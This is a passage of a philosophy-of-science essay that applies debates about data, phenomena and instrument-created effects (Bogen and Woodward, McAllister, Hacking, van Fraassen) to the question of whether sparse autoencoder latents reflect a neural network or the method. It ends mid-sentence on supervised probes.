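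Even if the world causes the whole of each reading, it doesn't follow that something in the world causes every component of it, so the argument fails. We can write 327.1 as 1 plus 326.1, but we have no reason to think that anything in the laboratory contributed the 1. McAllister replies to this kind of objection that the pattern is itself the evidence of its cause. But the series 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 can be subtracted from any five numbers, so finding it among the chemist's readings is no evidence about lead.

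His historical examples are more persuasive. Astronomers studying starlight used to disregard the absorption lines that atmospheric ozone added to their records. Elizabeth Griffin later reanalyzed those records to find out how ozone levels changed during the twentieth century. Such cases show that what some researchers discard as noise may have a cause that others want to study, but not that every series one can subtract has its own cause.

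### Woodward's reply

Woodward replies that phenomena are not patterns in data. The melting point of lead is a property of lead, and a neutral current is an interaction between particles. A pattern in data can be evidence for a phenomenon, but how good the evidence is depends on what caused the data.

Apel illustrates the difference between a pattern and a phenomenon with the discovery of a planet orbiting the star 51 Pegasi, which the astronomers Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz announced in 1995. They had measured how fast the star was moving toward or away from us, and a regular wave fitted the measurements well. A planet tugging on the star would produce such a wave, but so might pulsations of the star or spots on its surface as it turned. Everyone could agree on the pattern and still disagree about the phenomenon, so Mayor and Queloz had to rule out the other causes. Other methods of finding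 the same planet would have produced different patterns.

The readings for lead are a similar case. Suppose the chemist alternated between two thermometers, and the second reads half a degree too high. Then pattern B reflects the difference between the thermometers, lead melts at about 327.3 degrees, and the average of all five readings is 0.2 degrees too high. If the thermometers agree, the alternation is probably an accident of five readings, and 327.5 is the better estimate. The five numbers are the same in both cases. The chemist can find out which case holds by putting both thermometers in the same bath, but not by deciding which pattern to call a phenomenon.

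Astronomers at the Parkes radio telescope in Australia once faced a real problem of this kind. In *What's the Signal?*, Creel and Colaço describe how the telescope picked up short radio pulses, called perytons, whose cause was unknown for four years. Because perytons resembled fast radio bursts, which seemed to come from far outside the solar system, they cast doubt on the origin of those bursts too. But perytons occurred only during the working week. Emily Petroff and colleagues eventually reproduced them by opening the door of the break-room microwave oven while it was running. The perytons stopped when the observatory banned use of the oven during telescope hours.

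Creel and Colaço point out that the perytons, which came from an oven, had a stronger and more stable pattern than the real bursts. Strength and stability alone would therefore have favored the perytons. Woodward's 1989 description excludes patterns that come from the local environment, but the astronomers still had to discover that the perytons came from it. They did so by finding and controlling a cause, which supports Woodward's reply to McAllister. Creel and Colaço argue that researchers' interests determine which phenomenon they investigate, but not what counts as a phenomenon.

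Woodward says that scientists approach data with well-supported assumptions, for example that the melting point of an element depends only on its atomic number. McAllister objects that the support for such an assumption can only be a pattern in some earlier data set, and that we can also ask why that pattern counts. By the same reasoning, the bath test just gives the chemist more readings, which also contain every possible pattern. He points out that even a data set of all the observations anyone will ever make would divide into pattern and noise in endless ways.

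This is true, but if earlier results can never justify preferring one pattern to another, they can't justify any other conclusion that goes beyond the data either, including that a microwave oven caused the perytons. For this reason, Brading argues in *Autonomous patterns and scientific realism* that McAllister must offer more than general skepticism. She compares his point with a familiar one about Newton's first law, that a body moves uniformly unless a force acts on it. We can treat any body as free of forces and then invent forces to explain how everything else moves, but it is still a substantial discovery that one way of assigning forces works with simple laws for all the bodies. Similarly, every pattern is trivially present in the data, but only some recur when scientists repeat the procedure or use a different one.

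### When several patterns fit and predict

Sometimes several patterns in the same data predict successfully. McAllister's best example is the faint microwave radiation that reaches us from all over the sky. Cosmologists find at least five patterns in measurements of it. One is a uniform glow at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, which they take as evidence that matter and radiation separated in the early universe. Another is a temperature difference of a few thousandths of a degree between opposite sides of the sky, which they attribute to the Earth's motion. Much smaller temperature fluctuations, on an angular scale of about one degree, are evidence that the universe is flat.

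According to McAllister, Woodward suggested that a pattern does not correspond to a phenomenon if the noise left over is not random. The microwave data count against this as a general rule. Subtracting the uniform glow leaves all the other patterns, but the glow is still real. A regular remainder seems to indicate another cause. For instance, the remainders of pattern A alternate between negative and positive, which is a reason to check the thermometers but not to deny that lead has a melting point.

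Woodward's reply otherwise applies easily to the microwave data. The patterns have different causes, which cosmologists can investigate separately, so there are several phenomena and no need to choose between them. The example would refute the claim that each data set is evidence for only one phenomenon. Bogen and Woodward's argument doesn't need that claim, though McAllister thinks their examples suggest it.

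The planets are a harder case. Kepler's ellipse and Newton's corrected curve describe the same motion, with the same causes, and both predict a planet's position. Newton's predictions are more accurate, but the ellipse is simpler and often good enough. According to McAllister, the philosopher Daniel Dennett noticed that many patterns, with different amounts of noise, can support good predictions from the same data. So it seems that either many patterns are real or which ones are real depends on how much noise an observer will tolerate.

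The causes of planetary motion explain why the ellipse works and how far off it will be, since the pull of the other planets accounts for the difference. They don't determine which of these curves is *the* phenomenon of planetary motion. Someone has to choose how much accuracy to require, but the planet's actual path then determines whether an ellipse is accurate enough. No choice of tolerance makes a square orbit predict as well as an ellipse of the same size.

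Woodward's reply therefore answers the claim that phenomena are up to the investigator, but it doesn't show that there is always one correct description of them. Brading reaches a similar conclusion. She thinks that only robust patterns, which scientists can reproduce and reach in several ways, should count as phenomena. But different patterns are robust in different contexts and relative to different interests, and she argues that neither robustness nor a theory's success shows that the world has a unique structure. She still concedes much less than McAllister wants, because her robustness requirement excludes almost all of his infinitely many patterns.

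### Rival accounts of phenomena

Bruce Glymour (2000), in *Data and Phenomena*, thinks that both sides have made an unnecessary distinction. Statisticians already distinguish a sample, the cases someone has measured, from the population, all the cases it is supposed to represent. The chemist's five readings are a sample, and their mean estimates the mean of all the readings that the same procedure would give. According to Glymour, if "data" and "phenomena" are new names for the structure of the sample and of the population, they add nothing. If they mean something else, we still don't need them, because statisticians can infer the population's structure from the sample's without them. He also denies that the evidence for theories has to depend on theory in the way McAllister's account implies.

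Glymour holds that the investigator has nothing to stipulate once it is clear which population is meant. The population's mean does not depend on whether anyone estimates it correctly. He therefore keeps the independence that Bogen and Woodward want but drops their terminology.

Apel replies that Glymour relies on the same mistaken identification of phenomena with patterns. A planet is not part of any population of measurements, even if the measurements are good evidence that it exists. The half-degree error raises the same problem for the melting point, because the mean of all the readings the second thermometer would ever give is still half a degree above the temperature at which lead melts. We could avoid this by defining the population as the readings of a perfect thermometer, but that definition requires the distinction between the readings and the melting point. Glymour is right about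 the statistical step from some readings to the rest, but Bogen and Woodward's distinction is useful for the further step from readings to what caused them. Apel notes that his reply assumes Bogen and Woodward are describing what scientists mean by "phenomenon", and that Glymour's complaint might stand if they were only introducing a technical term.

Michela Massimi proposes a position between McAllister's and Bogen and Woodward's, inspired by Immanuel Kant. Kant held that we can experience objects only because the mind supplies certain concepts, including that of cause. Massimi argues that investigators likewise have to bring causal concepts to their data before they have a phenomenon to explain. Galileo, for example, divided the motion of a falling body into a part that followed a simple law and a part due to air resistance and other disturbances. He could hardly have done so without some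 idea of which causes mattered.

For a Kantian, then, phenomena depend partly on inquirers, but individual investigators can't stipulate them as McAllister proposed in 1997. The blog post *50 words for snow constructing phenomena* raises what it calls a starting problem. If we need a theory of causes and relevance to pick out a phenomenon, it is hard to see how anyone could begin in a field that has no theory yet. Perhaps people begin with crude causal knowledge from elsewhere. The astronomers at Parkes had no theory of perytons, but they knew that natural signals would be as likely on weekends as on weekdays.

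The more serious question is whether needing a concept to *identify* something makes the thing itself depend on the concept. Nobody could have reported the melting point of lead before there were temperature scales, but lead presumably melted just as it does now. A Kantian can say that a theory always explains something already described in concepts. This seems right, but it is compatible with Woodward's claim that the causes of the data existed before anyone described them.

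Apel's own proposal is that being a phenomenon is a role. A state of affairs, such as a planet's orbiting 51 Pegasi, can play this role if it could serve as evidence for scientific claims, those claims could explain it, and scientists have good enough reasons to accept that it is the case. The planet was a theoretical hypothesis while it was still a serious possibility that the star was pulsating instead. It became a phenomenon once astronomers had good reason to reject the alternatives, and it could become a hypothesis again if new evidence undermined it.

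Apel therefore rejects both a fixed boundary between theories and claims about phenomena and the rule that phenomena are explained but do not explain anything themselves. The planet explains why the star's speed changes. Even the melting point of lead can explain, in a modest way, why a series of readings had a mean of 326.43 degrees rather than 370.

On this account the planet exists independently of astronomers, but its *status* as a phenomenon depends on them, much as a rock is there whether or not sailors use it as a landmark. This fits scientific usage and explains why McAllister's view is tempting, since what scientists treat as a phenomenon changes with their questions and evidence. But it doesn't help distinguish a phenomenon from an artifact. Scientists can have good reasons for a claim that later turns out to be false, and Apel's criteria don't replace checking causes.

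### Models inferred directly from data

In *The Interplay of Data, Models, and Theories in Machine Learning*, Norelli, Votsis and Williamson accept that data differ from phenomena but deny that scientists need phenomena as a step between data and theory. They support this with medical models that researchers infer from data and then test on new data.

One neural network won a 2017 competition to detect lung cancer. Its makers trained it on scans of nodules, small growths in the lung, each labeled malignant or benign. Doctors often treat a nodule's size as the main sign of cancer, but the network could still tell malignant nodules from benign ones when researchers matched them for size. It must have been using other properties, such as shape or texture, although it was not clear which. A second model, trained on patients' smoking histories and reported symptoms, picked out chest pain as an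 important sign that more traditional models had undervalued.

Their other main example is the causal Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects that also gives the probability of each variable for every combination of its direct causes. For instance, clouds make rain more likely, and rain makes wet grass more likely. Researchers can use algorithms to construct such a network from data and then predict the effects of an intervention. One team used this approach to divide breast cancers into five groups with different disease mechanisms, and a type of brain cancer into six. Norelli, Votsis and Williamson say that no phenomena come between data and theory in this approach.

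These examples are good evidence that researchers can find relationships in data without starting from a theory of them. It is less clear that the research in these examples leaves out phenomena. The labels on the lung scans came from examining tissue and following patients, so someone had inferred from other data which nodules were malignant before training began. The mechanisms of breast cancer also look very much like phenomena in Bogen and Woodward's sense, since they are general features of tumors that could show up in other data. A causal network of these mechanisms may be both a low-level theory and a description of phenomena, as Apel's account allows.

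Norelli, Votsis and Williamson acknowledge that "directly" does not mean "purely". The people who train a model choose its settings, and a causal network relies on an assumption about how causes produce data. Under this assumption, called the causal Markov condition, a variable is statistically independent of everything except its own effects once we know its direct causes. If the condition fails, for example because the researchers left out a common cause of two variables, the algorithm may draw an arrow between them where there is no causal link. The reliability of the inference therefore depends on whether the assumption holds, as Woodward would expect.

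## Hacking on the creation of phenomena by instruments

McAllister thinks that investigators decide which phenomena there are by choosing which patterns to study. Ian Hacking makes a more physical claim, that many phenomena come into existence with the equipment experimenters build. In *The creation of phenomena* (1983), a chapter of *Representing and Intervening*, he argues that scientists often create the phenomena "which then become the centrepieces of theory", whereas the usual account is that they discover phenomena in nature and then explain them. He complains that philosophers have neglected the role of experiments in creating phenomena so badly that it has no name.

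For Renaissance astronomers, "saving the phenomena" meant devising a system of calculation that fitted the known regularities of the sky. Later philosophers borrowed the phrase, and Hacking points out that they assumed somebody had already found the phenomena. This is reasonable for planets, which exist independently of us, but Hacking thinks that nature offers few such regularities and that most of those in physics come from laboratories.

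Keyser (2017), in *Experimental effects and causal representations*, explains that Hacking uses "phenomenon" to mean a noteworthy regularity that people can discern, and "effect" to mean nearly the same thing. The words differ mostly in their associations. "Phenomenon" suggests someone who watches the stars without interfering, while "effect" suggests experimenters such as Compton and Curie, who intervened to produce something regular. Hacking (1991), in *Speculation, Calculation and the Creation of Phenomena*, ranks producing stable phenomena as the most important thing experiments do, above testing theories and generating data.

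### The Hall effect

Hacking's main example comes from an 1879 experiment by Edwin Hall, a graduate student at Johns Hopkins University. Hall passed an electric current along a strip of gold leaf in a magnetic field and found a small voltage across the strip, at right angles to both the current and the field.

Physicists now explain this as follows. The magnetic field pushes the moving charges toward one edge of the strip. They build up there until the electric force pushing them back is equally strong, and the build-up produces a voltage between the edges:

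$$V_H = \frac{I B}{n q t}$$

Here $I$ is the current, $B$ is the field strength, $n$ is the number of mobile charges per unit volume, $q$ is the charge on each, and $t$ is the thickness of the strip. Gold has about $5.9 \times 10^{28}$ mobile electrons per cubic meter. For a current of 0.1 amperes and a field of 0.5 tesla, the formula gives about 53 microvolts for leaf 0.1 micrometers thick, but only about 5 nanovolts for a strip one millimeter thick.

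Even with gold leaf, the effect is hard to detect. If the leaf is a centimeter wide and the two contacts on its edges are out of line by one millimeter, the ordinary voltage along the strip adds at least 2 millivolts, roughly forty times the voltage Hall was looking for. An experimenter can separate the two by reversing the magnet, which reverses the Hall voltage but not the ordinary voltage.

According to *Discovery of Hall effect*, Hall's professor, Henry Rowland, had already tried an almost identical arrangement without success. Gustav Wiedemann's standard work of 1872 described a similar experiment as showing that no such effect existed. Hall attributed Rowland's failure to the thickness of the metal and switched to gold leaf on Rowland's advice.

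Hacking suggests that the Hall effect "does not exist outside of certain kinds of apparatus", at least in a pure state, though he accepts that most people would say Hall discovered it. Engineers now produce it routinely in devices. Hacking adds the qualification that if the same arrangement occurs anywhere in nature, with nothing interfering, the effect occurs there too.

### From rare effects to created ones

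We can set out the argument in steps:

1. A phenomenon is a noteworthy regularity that people can discern.
2. In nature many causes act at once and obscure each other, so few such regularities occur there.
3. To get a regular effect, experimenters have to build an arrangement in which a few causes act undisturbed, and the effect tends to fall apart when they change the arrangement.
4. So in most cases the regularity did not exist until somebody built the apparatus.
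5. So the experimenters created the phenomenon.

Hacking also thinks that scientists mostly improve an experiment until it produces the effect regularly, and that it is therefore misleading to say they repeat experiments. This supports step 3, since Hall succeeded by changing Rowland's experiment.

Step 2 is a claim about what happens to occur in the universe, so it can be wrong about a particular effect. Simons and Vagelli, in *Were experiments ever neglected?*, report that Hacking used lasers and masers as examples of phenomena that might not have occurred anywhere before people made them. Masers amplify microwaves as lasers amplify light. Physicists built the first one on Earth in the 1950s, but in the 1960s radio astronomers found natural masers in clouds of interstellar gas, so the phenomenon had occurred before people made it.

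Rowland's failure causes more trouble, because it affects step 4 in Hacking's own main example. Rowland also passed a current through metal in a magnetic field, so by Hacking's condition there should have been a sideways voltage in that metal too, presumably one too small for Rowland's instruments to detect. Hacking can answer that a voltage nobody can discern is not yet a phenomenon. This answer is consistent but relies entirely on the definition in step 1. The magnetic push on moving charges already occurred in every current-carrying wire near a magnet, and Hall added a regular voltage that people could measure. On this point, the 1991 paper carefully claims only that very few phenomena occur in nature "in any readily discernible way".

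### Creating an effect without making it up

If experimenters create phenomena, they might seem free to create any they like. Simons and Vagelli quote the philosopher Hans Radder, who asks how scientific knowledge can be about a reality independent of humans if that reality depends so thoroughly on human work.

Hacking answers that experimenters build the arrangement but don't decide what happens in it. Once the current is flowing through gold leaf in a magnetic field, the voltage depends on the quantities in the formula and not on what Hall hoped to find. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had used the same example. *Facts-Well-Put* (Baird and Nordmann, 1994) quotes a passage in which Peirce says that by "Hall's phenomenon" an experimenter means what "surely will happen to everybody in the living future" who fulfills certain conditions, rather than any particular past event.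 A made-up effect won't happen to everybody who fulfills the conditions.

Peirce's definition also makes it harder to say that Hall created anything. If the phenomenon is the fact that a voltage appears whenever the conditions hold, this was presumably already a fact in 1878, although nobody had confirmed it. Hall could create the first clear instance of the voltage, but not the fact that it appears under those conditions.

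The sociologists Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar went further than Hacking. In *Laboratory Life* (1979) they studied research on TRF, a substance in the brain that makes the pituitary gland release another hormone. According to Simons and Vagelli, Latour and Woolgar held that TRF became a fact only after 1969, through a series of laboratory events and negotiations, and that a change in laboratory norms might turn it back into an artifact. For support they cited the French philosopher Gaston Bachelard, who had written in 1931 that modern science invents and constructs new phenomena rather than simply finding them. Hacking also saw a strong similarity between Bachelard's position and his own, but he held that phenomena, once created, remain phenomena whatever happens later.

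Hacking also limits the thesis to phenomena. Iseda's *Did Hacking Convert?* quotes a 1992 paper in which Hacking says he never thought electrons were created, but did think the photoelectric effect "in a pure state" was. In this effect, light knocks out electrons that were already in the metal. Hacking believes electrons are real because experimenters can use them to affect other things.

This distinction is enough to answer Latour and Woolgar, because TRF would still act on the pituitary gland if a laboratory changed its norms.

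More worryingly, Hacking argues in the 1992 paper that laboratory sciences become stable because researchers adjust their theories, equipment and methods of analysis to one another until they reach a "tailor-made fit". Martínez (2025), in *Leviathan and the Air Pump*, explains that Hacking groups the elements of an experiment into ideas, things and marks, and that researchers can modify any of them. Iseda concludes that Hacking had not given up his realism about entities. But if researchers keep adjusting everything until it agrees, the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. It is still some evidence, because adjustment can fail. Joseph Weber kept defending his gravitational wave signals for years, but other laboratories could not reproduce them.

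### Whether manufacture is a mark of data

Bogen and Woodward say in footnote 6 of their 1988 paper that Hacking's notion of phenomena resembles theirs in several respects. They grant that physicists manufacture some phenomena, such as a number of those in very high energy accelerators, but deny that this is true of phenomena in general. They say that rarity in nature and manufacture in the laboratory are "more characteristic of data".

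Their neutral current example supports them, since physicists had to contrive ways to produce the records. Some of the physicists at first wanted to look for neutrinos scattering off electrons, a simple process with little background. It happens so rarely that they would have had too few events to draw a conclusion, so they chose the messier collisions with protons and neutrons. They had to make this compromise to get enough data, but it did not affect whether neutral currents occur.

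Bogen and Woodward therefore reject step 1 of Hacking's argument. A phenomenon in their sense doesn't have to be discernible, so it can occur throughout nature even when other causes hide it. Without step 1, the fact that causes obscure each other no longer shows that phenomena are rare.

The Hall effect, however, is a problem for the footnote. It is a phenomenon by Bogen and Woodward's criteria, because it has few causes, different laboratories can detect it with different meters, and a theory of metals can explain it. The data are the meter readings. Yet people mostly encounter the effect in equipment built to produce it. So whether something is manufactured is a separate question from whether it is data or a phenomenon. Hacking doesn't confuse data with phenomena, since the 1992 paper counts data among the marks that an experiment produces.

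Much of this dispute is about what "phenomenon" means. For Bogen and Woodward, the phenomenon at CERN was the exchange of a Z boson, which also happens outside laboratories. In Hacking's sense, the phenomenon was the discernible regularity that showers without a muon kept appearing in Gargamelle, which required a neutrino beam and a bubble chamber. Each side could accept both statements. Whether "most" phenomena are manufactured then depends on which sense one uses.

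Bogen and Woodward suspect an artifact when a supposed phenomenon varies greatly with the details of the detection procedure, whereas Hacking expects genuine effects to disappear when conditions change. These views are compatible only if we separate the conditions that produce an effect from the means of detecting it. Switching off Hall's magnet removes a cause of the voltage, so the voltage should disappear. But if it disappeared when we replaced the meter with an equally sensitive one, which removes no cause, we would have good reason to suspect the first meter.

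Training a sparse autoencoder leaves the large network unchanged. Changing the dictionary size is therefore more like replacing the meter in a Hall effect experiment than weakening the magnet, although the new meter may be more or less sensitive. The fact that the Hall effect also appears only under particular conditions is not enough to defend a latent that appears at only one dictionary size.

### Occasions and characteristics

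The philosopher Peter Kroes distinguishes between creating an occasion on which an effect occurs and creating the effect's characteristics. Hall created the occasion by deciding when and where a current would flow through gold leaf in a magnetic field. He did not decide that the voltage would be at right angles to the current, or that it would be larger in thinner leaf. Step 5 therefore follows if "created" means that Hall provided the occasion, but not if it means that he gave the effect its characteristics.

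Hacking could probably accept this, since he says that the effect would occur wherever the right arrangement did. But the distinction between occasion and characteristics is not always clear, because experimenters control some characteristics too. For example, Hall could double the voltage by doubling the current.

One of Bachelard's examples, which Simons and Vagelli quote, helps here. A mass spectroscope separates isotopes, which are atoms of one element with different masses, by sending them along curved paths in a magnetic field. Bachelard says that these paths do not exist in nature and that people have to produce them technically. If the atoms each carry charge $q$ and have accelerated from rest through a voltage $V$, the radius of the path is

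$$r = \frac{1}{B}\sqrt{\frac{2mV}{q}}$$

where $m$ is the mass of the atom and $B$ is the strength of the field. By changing $V$ or $B$, the experimenter can make the circles almost any size. But at every setting, the circle for neon-22 is about 5% wider than the circle for neon-20, because $\sqrt{22/20} \approx 1.05$. The experimenter chooses the radius, and the masses of the atoms fix the ratio. To find out what an experimenter has contributed to a result, then, it helps to change the settings and see what stays the same. One run at one setting would give two radii and no way of telling which facts about them depended on the magnet.

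### Van Fraassen's engines of creation

Bas van Fraassen, whose account of theories Bogen and Woodward reject, agrees with Hacking on much of this. Keyser compares their views. In a 2008 book, van Fraassen uses Michael Heidelberger's terms to distinguish several roles of instruments. Some instruments represent relations between natural phenomena, and others imitate a natural phenomenon under controlled conditions. Productive instruments, which van Fraassen calls "engines of creation", give rise to phenomena people don't normally experience.

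In the seventeenth century, for example, Otto von Guericke rotated and rubbed a ball of sulfur until it glowed. Electrical glows already existed in nature, but van Fraassen counts the relationship between light, rotation, friction and sulfur as a new phenomenon. He prefers to say that von Guericke produced it, though he allows that von Guericke also discovered that the glow always occurs under certain general conditions. This is close to Hacking's view of the Hall effect. Keyser notes that both philosophers think such effects depend on particular arrangements, could occur in nature if those arrangements did, and teach us about nature.

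Van Fraassen doesn't deny any of the five steps, but he disagrees with Hacking about what created phenomena reveal. Hacking believes that we see real structures with microscopes. One of his reasons, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics*, is that it would be a preposterous coincidence if quite different kinds of microscope produced the same pattern of dots and the dots weren't real. Van Fraassen thinks that a microscope produces new things for us to observe and is not a window onto an invisible world.

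One can reject van Fraassen's view of microscopes and still accept his warning that taking an artificial phenomenon to imitate a natural one involves "a substantial theoretical claim". A glowing ball may look like a natural glow but have a different cause, so someone has to show that the two are alike in the relevant respects. The same has to be shown for an autoencoder and the network, even if the autoencoder's reconstructions closely match the network's activations.

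Keyser is more optimistic about what experimenters can learn from the effects they produce. They can change the conditions systematically to find out which causes matter, both in the thing under study and in the equipment. Effects that survive such changes may be uncommon, but Keyser considers them important for distinguishing what is intrinsic to the thing from what the instruments produce.

### Fabricating, bringing about and sharpening

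Someone who says that a method "created" a result may mean that it fabricated the result, brought about an instance of it, or selected and sharpened something already there. Whether we should believe the result depends heavily on which of these the method did.

N-rays are a case of fabrication. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation that seemed to make faint sparks and glowing screens slightly brighter. Other French scientists soon reported it too. Bogen and Woodward, relying on a study by Irving Klotz, attribute the error at least partly to the observers' state of mind, since physicists had recently found X-rays and other new radiation, and national pride made a French discovery welcome. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory, where a prism was supposed to spread the N-rays into a spectrum. He secretly removed the prism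 in the dark, and the observers went on reporting the spectrum.

The reports of N-rays were fairly regular, and no one had to lie to produce them. Their causes were probably expectation and the difficulty of judging faint light. Hacking's thesis does not defend N-rays, because no arrangement of equipment makes them occur.

Robert Boyle's air pump, which Robert Hooke built for him, removed most of the air from a glass vessel. Martínez explains that Hacking treats the pump as the emblem of laboratory science because it produced a new phenomenon, the vacuum, when Thomas Hobbes and others denied that a vacuum was possible. A vacuum was rare and artificial on the ground in seventeenth-century England, but the space between the stars is far emptier than Boyle's vessel. The pump created an instance of something real, and what people learned from it about vacuums also applied where there was no pump.

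Baird and Nordmann describe an instrument that is better understood as selecting and sharpening a phenomenon than as creating one. A pulse glass is a narrow tube with a bulb at each end, partly filled with water or alcohol and sealed after the maker has removed the air. The pressure inside is so low that the warmth of a hand makes the liquid boil. Benjamin Franklin set one up with an end against a small hole that let in cold winter air, and bubbles passed through it day and night. James Watt remarked that people had known about boiling in a vacuum long before. The glass let people display the process on demand, with almost nothing else going on.

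The effect was clear and stayed the same, but that did not settle what it showed, and descriptions of it changed. The bubbles seemed paradoxical to Franklin because each one left its source no smaller. Watt thought the device showed how boiling and the production of power depend on pressure, and William Hyde Wollaston later used a version of it to demonstrate the transmission of cold.

Selection also determines what researchers never see. Hacking (1990), reviewing a book by the historian Peter Galison, describes how large investments in equipment determine in advance which kinds of data physicists can collect. A physicist who had a change of mind could rebuild any part of a handmade tabletop device, but rebuilding part of an industrial plant is much harder.

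Sharpening can also turn into fabrication. A very high-contrast print of a photograph of a smoothly shaded wall shows a sharp edge between light and dark. One side of the wall really is lighter, but the printing creates the edge, and a different contrast setting would move or remove it. The border between a latent for one famous bridge and a latent for tourist attractions could similarly come from the autoencoder, even if the network does represent both.

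## What it means for a feature to belong to the network or to the method

To apply Bogen and Woodward's distinction to sparse autoencoders, we have to decide what the data are and what the phenomena would be. At CERN, the photographs were clearly the data. With an autoencoder, the data could be either the activations that go into it or the dictionary it learns. On Hacking's account, the latents could also be effects the autoencoder creates.

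### Activations, dictionaries and created effects

On the most natural reading, activations are data and latents are phenomena. Many properties of the text jointly produce each activation, and we can learn very little from a single one. The autoencoder separates out latents that recur across many texts, and researchers use them to explain what the network does.

Activations are unusual data, though, because an activation is a state of the network itself, and the same text should give the same activation every time. The chemist's readings scattered because of the thermometer and the chemist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers in this field can make exact observations and reproduce their experiments perfectly. According to Woodward, errors in data are mostly mistakes of perception or recording,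 such as misreading a dial, while claims about phenomena can also be wrong because of confounding factors, faulty analysis and the peculiarities of instruments. Recording mistakes hardly arise with activations, so nearly all the risk is in the step from activations to latents, and calling the latents phenomena assumes that this step has succeeded.

A latent is more like the mean of a chemist's measurements of lead's melting point than like the melting point itself. The mean, 327.5 degrees, is a result of analysis that estimates a property of lead. Nardini (2011) reports Harris's argument that what Bogen and Woodward call a phenomenon is really a model of data, a construct that contains the data's most salient features. This describes a trained dictionary well, though it is a poor description of a neutral current.

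We could instead treat each trained dictionary as an item of data. It depends on the seed, the dictionary size, the sparsity penalty and the training text, much as a Gargamelle photograph depended on the liquid, the shielding and the timing of the camera. The phenomenon would then be whatever recurs across many dictionaries. Differences between two dictionaries would not be alarming, since the chemist's readings differed too, and nobody would have to explain every latent. But dictionaries may agree because of what their training has in common. Every autoencoder is trained to rebuild activations from a few latents, which may distort the results in the same way each time. If latents recurred just as well when the network had learned nothing for them to reflect, recurrence alone would not show that we had found a phenomenon.

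The remaining possibility is that latents are created effects. This is true of the sparse code, which exists only when someone attaches an autoencoder to the network. But a method can create a result by fabricating it, by producing an instance of it, or by sharpening something already there, and only fabrication would make a latent an artifact.

*Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) gives an analogy for how fabrication could go unnoticed. Suppose someone prints every English word on its own sheet of paper and cuts each sheet into ten equal columns. Many of the strips will be duplicates, and one strip can help to rebuild many words. Those words have a strip in common because of the font and the cutting, not because of what they mean. Similarly, an autoencoder could rebuild activations perfectly without having found the parts of what the network represents.

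The analogy is limited because many latents respond to one recognizable subject, whereas a strip of paper wouldn't appear only in words about bridges. Grindrod grants that this is suggestive. Strong evidence against fabrication would be a method without an autoencoder finding the same property with the same borders, or the network relying on that property in ordinary operation. Turning a latent up by hand is weaker evidence. Grindrod calls it a somewhat artificial exercise because researchers usually have to push the latent beyond any strength it would normally reach.

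Treating dictionaries as data seems the best starting point, because it leaves open whether a particular latent is an artifact. Some latents in a dictionary may reflect the network closely, while others may be mostly products of the dictionary's training.

### Four claims about one latent

When researchers say that a network has a certain feature, they may be making any of these claims:

1. The activations contain information about the property.
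2. Autoencoders trained separately learn nearly the same direction for it.
3. The network, and not the autoencoder, fixes which cases the concept covers.
4. The network uses the direction in computing its output.

Information is the easiest of these to establish. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the standard examples: smoke carries information about fire, and a thermometer carries information about temperature. The philosopher Fred Dretske and others have argued that a system can represent the world only if it carries information about it. But a network doesn't necessarily use the information it carries. An activation might carry information about the number of letters in a sentence even if nothing later in the network depends on that number.

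A latent for words beginning with "a" shows how one claim can hold when another fails. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained autoencoders of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on Google's gemini-embedding-2. This embedding model turns a piece of text into a single vector with 3,072 entries. The researchers used the "a" direction in the largest dictionary as the reference and calculated how much of it went into latents in smaller dictionaries. The table tracks the latent closest to that direction across dictionary sizes and gives the share of each kind of word that activates it.

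| Dictionary size | Weight of the "a" direction | "ah" words | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.91 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 0.92 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 1.00 (the standard) | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Every row uses the same embedding model, so the information about first letters is there whichever dictionary we use. The "a" direction also recurs. Its weight stays above 0.9, and since the large dictionary's directions for different beginnings are almost perpendicular, the cosine similarity is probably about 0.9 too, well above the usual threshold of 0.7. But the set of words that activate the latent changes. At 2,048 latents, the "a" latent misses three quarters of the "ab" words, and separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" cover most of them. Each of those latents also contains some of the "a" direction. A researcher would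 therefore report that the "a" latent was stable if they compared only directions, but that it had broken up if they compared only the words that activate it.

Peng and colleagues think the broad border is the real one because it reappears in the largest dictionary. They also found that the gap disappears when the smaller autoencoders can use as many latents at once as the largest, so the narrow border probably came from the settings. It is still unclear whether the broad border belongs to the embedding model, and none of these numbers measures whether the feature is used. Because the model's output is the vector itself, testing use would require removing the "a" direction from the vector and checking whether, for example, search results changed.

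Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, trace some of the confusion to the word "feature", which can mean either a component inside the network (what philosophers call the vehicle of a representation) or the property that component stands for (its content). A recurring direction is evidence about the vehicle, but where a concept's borders lie is a question about content. Philosophers still disagree about what makes a representation stand for cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things, so we shouldn't expect cosine similarity to settle what a feature represents.

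In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), a post written while he was on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Lewis Smith describes a case in which the use and borders of a latent seem to diverge. Some latents from small language models seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in sentences with relative clauses, but the passages that activated them most strongly across the whole dataset suggested something narrower. Smith concludes, paraphrasing Ludwig Wittgenstein, that the meaning of such a unit is its use in the network, and that this use may vary from one computation to another. If so, a latent may not have a single set of borders.

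### Repeating a procedure and replacing it

Researchers can check a latent by retraining the autoencoder from a new seed, changing its settings, or looking for the same property with a different method, but none of these checks can expose an error that it repeats.

Retraining a sparse autoencoder with a new seed changes only its random starting weights. If a latent from the first run disappears, its presence in that run's dictionary was partly an accident. If it appears in a hundred runs, we can rule out such an accident, but not an error caused by the dictionary size, sparsity penalty or training text that all the runs shared.

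Changing the dictionary size or the sparsity penalty can show that a border depends on the researcher's choices, as it did for the "a" latent. A latent's disappearance is harder to interpret here, because a smaller dictionary may have no room for it. The autoencoder must still build activations out of a few directions at every size, so this check can't detect errors caused by that requirement.

For that we need a method without the requirement, such as a supervised probe. The researcher picks a property, labels a set of texts according to whether they have it, and trains a small classifier on the activations. A linear probe predicts that a text has the property when

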